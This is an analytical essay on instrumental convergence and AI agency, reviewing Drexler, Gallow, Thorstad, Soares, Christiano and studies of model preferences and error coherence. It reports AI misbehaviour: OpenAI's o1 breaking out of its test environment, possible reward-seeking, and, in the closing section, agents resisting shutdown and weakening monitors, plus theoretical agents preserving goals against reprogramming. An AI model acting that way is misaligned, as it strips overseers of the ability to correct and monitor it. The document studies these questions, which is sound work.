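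### Reasoning about goals and acting on them

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Drexler restates his objection more simply. He writes that the convergence argument assumes systems that act on final goals, but many discussions apply it to systems that can merely reason about them. For example, a language model helping a novelist with a thriller may work out that the villain should disable the alarm and then bribe the guard. This is good instrumental reasoning about the villain's goal, but the robbery is not a goal of the model's own.

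This distinction is sound, but a system can easily move from one side of it to the other. If someone gives the same model access to a computer and tells it to carry out a plan, its reasoning about a goal then guides its actions. Drexler accepts that training, imitation of people or commercial pressure can make AI systems goal-directed. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people can change, and contrasts it with the foundational drives of living things.

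The essay also mistakenly describes final goals as long-term by definition. In Bostrom's usage, a final goal can be as brief as making 32 paperclips. If all final goals had to be long-term, Drexler would need another term for bounded goals, but the paperclip dispute would not change.

### When something useful is worth pursuing

Bostrom's convergence thesis is that certain things would help agents with many different goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental divergence* (2024). Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. In his example of a bounded task, a superintelligence wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay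 the delivery.

Gallow raises the question of why an intelligent machine must have desires at all, but sets it aside. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Bostrom's assumption of an agent with unknown desires, and models those desires by giving each possible course of the world an independent random value. This agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

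An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose goals are chosen at random, tends to choose acts with predictable results. The expected utility of an unpredictable act is an average over the random values of many possible outcomes, so it usually lies near the middle and is seldom the highest.

It also tends to keep its options open. Suppose a game offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when the agent takes one. If the prizes' values come from the same distribution, the first has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so there is an 80% chance that the agent waits.

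Finally, it tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. If it changes them, it gets an outcome with one random value, whereas keeping them lets it choose the better of two outcomes. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option two times out of three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Keeping options open can even conflict with survival. An agent will probably play a round of Russian roulette if surviving lets it choose again and the safe alternative doesn't. Gallow told critics of an earlier draft that power-seeking plans are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but less likely because they are less predictable, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger.

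These results depend heavily on the random desires. Gallow's agent may care as much about taking a break from calculating pi as about how many digits it calculates. He points out that earlier formal work, including models by Benson-Tilsen and Soares supporting convergence, typically leaves out such preferences about the agent's own choices. Neither approach describes commercial AI very well. Developers train systems to get results such as working code, and extra computing power often helps with those, so convergence may be stronger for real systems than for Gallow's agent. But developers can also penalise harmful ways of getting results, which a random draw doesn't capture either.

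Even the bias towards preserving desires is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and others, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about an agent whose goals drift, but less convincing about one that sees the change coming. A paperclip maximiser that expects someone to reprogram it tomorrow still wants paperclips today, and can calculate that there will be fewer of them if it lets this happen.

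Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic question of what it means to promote a goal. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal by making success more likely. The thousandth recount of 32 paperclips would then promote the goal, however slightly it raised the chance of success. Whether the recount is worth the effort is a separate question.

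### How much power?

Even if agents would seek some power, it doesn't follow that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims that power is useful, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. His example is that money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe works only if agents lack such competing values or hold them too weakly to be restrained by them.

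A common reply is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from the ones we would want them to have. Thorstad answers that small differences would not be enough to make a system overthrow humanity. For example, a machine that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but would be very unlikely to do so. He also thinks that advanced systems will understand instructions too well to carry them out in absurd ways. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

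The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still behave differently when it has a task to finish. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom replies to a similar objection that the AI would know what we meant but would care about the goal we had actually given it. Thorstad has a stronger case in asking for evidence about the degree of misalignment, since examples of machines that learn slightly wrong goals do not show that the errors would become catastrophic.

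Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is common. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In an Atari game, for example, staying alive helps both a player that wants to finish and one that is just curious. Alexander Turner and colleagues use related theorems to argue that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. Thorstad argues that these theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim.

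In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory is more useful than an army to an agent that wants a vaccine, but less useful to one that wants territory. The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which would give it both, and Tarsney concludes that the claim is better at predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power.

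This is close to the case that worried Bostrom most. In 2012 he wrote that an agent would place a very high value on becoming more intelligent if it had fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, able to shape the future as it liked. Neither condition applies to a system that translates one sentence and then stops.

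## Will agents appear anyway, because they are useful or because training produces them?

Even if intelligence and agency are separable in principle, they could still arrive together for either of two reasons. Companies might build agents because customers want them, just as phone makers include cameras that aren't needed for calls. Or companies might train systems to do difficult work and find that those systems behave like agents. Old-fashioned light bulbs similarly gave off heat, though nobody bought them for it, because the filament had to be hot to glow.

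### Customers want results

People mostly want things done, and advice is only a step towards that. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a driver would rather arrive without having driven than get good directions from Google Maps. A tool leaves a person to act on its advice, and as the tool gets faster, that person accounts for a larger share of the delay. If software takes a minute to prepare a decision and someone takes another minute to approve it, making the software infinitely fast would only double the rate of decisions, because the approval would still take a minute.

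The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

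Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to compute will learn more efficiently. An agent can also give advice without acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

This part of the case relies on a very broad idea of action. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process as an action, but a network can make that choice without aiming at any state of the world. Language models also get much of their knowledge from predicting existing text, which involves no action. The economic argument is stronger because it depends only on customers preferring finished work to advice.

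### One agent or many services?

Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value. He compares them with a pool of services, some of which can act, rather than with a tool that only gives advice. He thinks the pool could perform the same functions and would give people more opportunities to inspect and control the work. For example, a shop could let one service order stock and another plan deliveries without anyone approving each step, and no single system would be running the business. The delay caused by waiting for people is therefore a reason to automate, but not necessarily to build a general agent.

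In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo posed a dilemma for this plan. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was broadly sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he thought the model would fail later.

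Ngo doubted that complex jobs can be divided neatly into separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. So he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Developers could let training discover how to divide the work, and Ngo expected this to work better than any division people designed. But people might then have no idea what each part did, and if such parts counted as services, so would the lobes of the brain.

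A pool of services also needs something to coordinate it. Ngo argued that an overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and enough time to carry out complex plans, and that an overseer with a goal could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well, in which case they would disagree about how much this would reduce performance. Ngo also expected companies to remove executives who could no longer improve on AI advice, and perhaps to give the resulting system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, by Ngo's account, thought it more relevant than other threats.

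Language models have weakened Ngo's essay example, because one model can write a long brief that another model, or a person, can read. But he was right that services needing the same abilities would tend to share a system, as services built on a foundation model now do. Because each of these services can do so much, they are easy to combine but hard to check.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, modestly defended Drexler's forecast when he discussed the report in 2019. He thought CAIS was more likely than any particular alternative, which could be true even if CAIS was unlikely overall. For example, if CAIS had a 30% chance and seven alternatives had 10% each, CAIS would be the most likely single outcome, but there would be a 70% chance of one of the others.

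### Long tasks and wanting

Training might produce agents even if nobody sets out to build them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to do long, difficult tasks and the tendency to behave as if one wants things are more or less the same thing. By "wants" he meant only the observable behaviour of steering back towards a target whatever obstacles come up.

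Soares's reason was that nobody can plan a long task completely in advance. Suppose a biologist will run 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and the best next experiment always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover 3^20 sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. It is much easier to run one experiment, look at the result and decide what to do next with the aim in mind. A system that does this reliably will look as if it wants to achieve the aim. Soares added that this need not be the aim its developers intended.

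Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system could be good at finding actions that lead to X without wanting X. If someone asked it for actions that lead to Y, it might find those just as well. The task can be any length, since someone can ask again after every experiment. On Soares's definition, this system wants whatever it was last instructed to pursue. Christiano objected that arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't control by changing the instructions and can't reliably test.

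Whether a system is an agent depends largely on where one draws its boundary. A simple program can ask a model for the next step, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The model may only answer questions, but the program and model together pursue a target despite obstacles. This makes them an agent, and a dangerous one if the target is bad, but the target is a line of text that someone can edit. That is less reassuring if the model has also learned an aim of its own. Christiano himself thought AI systems were likely to end up with reward as their goal, and the o3 experiments give that worry some support.

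Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky took the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the book's online supplement, AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and engineers can't make them docile just by wishing it. It also notes that companies are trying to build agents because users want them, which is Gwern's argument. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That is wanting in Soares's sense, since the model got round an obstacle, but it did so to complete the task people had set it, so the case doesn't show that it had an aim of its own.

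### How Drexler's position changed

In 2019 Drexler thought services would leave little reason to build general agents. When he reviewed his report in 2023, he wrote that language models might make such agents "more directly accessible than previously thought" and that their development "seems likely". But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than services.

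One reply to Drexler was that a general agent would be very valuable to someone who wanted to delegate an open-ended job, such as making money, with almost no supervision. Another was that armed forces might want a unified system because it could react faster than a chain of services. People could build general agents for either reason even if the agents didn't benefit society as a whole, because it is enough that they benefit whoever pays for them.

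Drexler also acknowledged in 2023 that imitation could produce agents. He wrote that language models had shown that intelligence could emerge without goals, but that they could easily play the role of a system with goals and "hence become" one. The same model might pursue a bounded task or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

In his 2025 essay, Drexler treated imitation as one source of contingent agency, along with reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that maintain goals over time, and economic pressure. Models learn from the writing of people who value their lives, seek power and make long-term plans, and can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. Drexler thinks better training, technical constraints and governance can deal with such patterns, but that foundational drives like those of animals would be harder to counter.

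He argues that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Boudry writes that if nobody asks today's systems anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". This is true of a model waiting for a prompt, but not of an agent that a user has set up to look for new work every hour without further prompting.

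Even if agency is contingent, agents could be common, because the conditions that produce them could be present almost everywhere. For example, developers of leading language models train them on human writing, generally use reinforcement learning, and face commercial pressure. Gwern and Soares could accept that agency is contingent and still expect agents to appear. The remaining disagreement is about how well people can remove the causes of agency or correct the results. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about this than Drexler.

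In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his writing, Drexler treats current AI as support for his view. He says "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks and do not pursue goals autonomously. For large projects, he recommends a pattern that human institutions already use, in which competing models propose plans, people choose between them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring systems report problems. He accepts that people may build unified agents, and he admits the title *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* omits important qualifiers.

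### Agents that can do a day's work

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent repairing a large program reads the code, tests a possible cause of the fault and, if that is wrong, tries another. Because it chooses actions to get the program working, it is an agent, even if it is also a service. Drexler allows for this, since his pool of services can include agents that focus on particular tasks.

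Soares was right that systems able to do long tasks would keep adjusting their efforts to reach a target. Christiano was also right, at least in ordinary use, because the same agent will work just as persistently on a different program tomorrow if told to. Drexler's description of these agents as task-focused fits most of what they visibly do. But successful work can't show that the description is complete, because an agent with a lasting goal of its own might do its assigned work as a means to that goal. Researchers have looked for other evidence in models' stated preferences and in their failures.

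### Do models have utility functions?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a single utility function could explain a language model's preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, presenting each pair in both orders.

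Models sometimes answer inconsistently, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the number in the brackets is 1 and the probability that the model prefers x to y is about 84%. If one set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, those choices fit a single ranking.

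The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. The results on power were partly reassuring, since more capable models generally disliked outcomes that gave AI coercive power, although some models were exceptions.

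A model can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal, just as a film reviewer can rank 500 films without ever trying to make one. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who repeated the test got about six, and then 1.7 after rewording the question to state that the people in the other option would die. Mazeika replied that the new wording described different states of the world, but accepted that the models don't have a single utility function.

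Later studies suggest that models do have these rankings, but that the rankings are a poor guide to how the models act. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models on four subjects, including religion and public policy. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but the paper found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from choices with uncertain outcomes, and finds that these revealed preferences describe a model's actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. But revealed preferences may also be less coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies models' choices between realistic tasks, cites work that found them only moderately coherent.

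This is evidence against treating today's models as maximisers of one utility function. The models could still have narrower goals that guide them in some situations, and a questionnaire about parrots and property rights might easily miss those goals.

### How capable models fail

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study the errors of AI models. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into a consistent part, the squared bias, and a scattered part, the variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, whereas one that picks a different answer each time has a lot of variance. They defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance:

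error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. To check that this wasn't just an effect of hard questions taking longer, they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

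The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, AI that does long tasks may not develop the coherent wants that worry Soares.

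RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a model can count as more incoherent simply because it has so little bias. Consider two models:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 8 | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| Larger model | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The larger model makes less error of both kinds, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased with model size. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

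The finding about longer reasoning may also have another explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can probably make more answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter might then reflect the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

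The choice of tasks matters most for the dispute about agency. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known target, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. On such tasks, a model that sought only its grader's approval would try to give the right answer, and its mistakes could be as scattered as any other model's. The researchers worry that if a training objective is badly specified, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore some evidence against the idea that models pursue a strange goal everywhere, but very little evidence against the idea that they seek reward.

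### When agents overstep

Some AI agents have resisted shutdown or weakened the systems that monitor them. Several explanations are possible, and none can yet be ruled out in general. An agent may have misread its instructions, for instance by taking permission to fix a program as permission to change anything that gets in the way. It may have persisted too far with its task because training rewarded it for finishing. Or it may have learned a goal that shutdown or monitoring would obstruct.

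A single incident could look the same in all these cases, but further tests could help tell them apart. If the agent misread its instructions, clearer ones should prevent the problem. An agent that is just too persistent should accept shutdown when it has no unfinished work. An agent with a learned goal might resist shutdown across unrelated tasks, even when resisting made it worse at its current task.

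A learned goal that lasted from one task to the next would be the most serious problem for Drexler's reading of today's agents. An agent that pursued a single task too persistently would still fit his description of them as task-focused, but it would weaken the reassurance he draws from that description, because an agent whose only goal is to finish a one-day job could still disable a monitor that is slowing it down.
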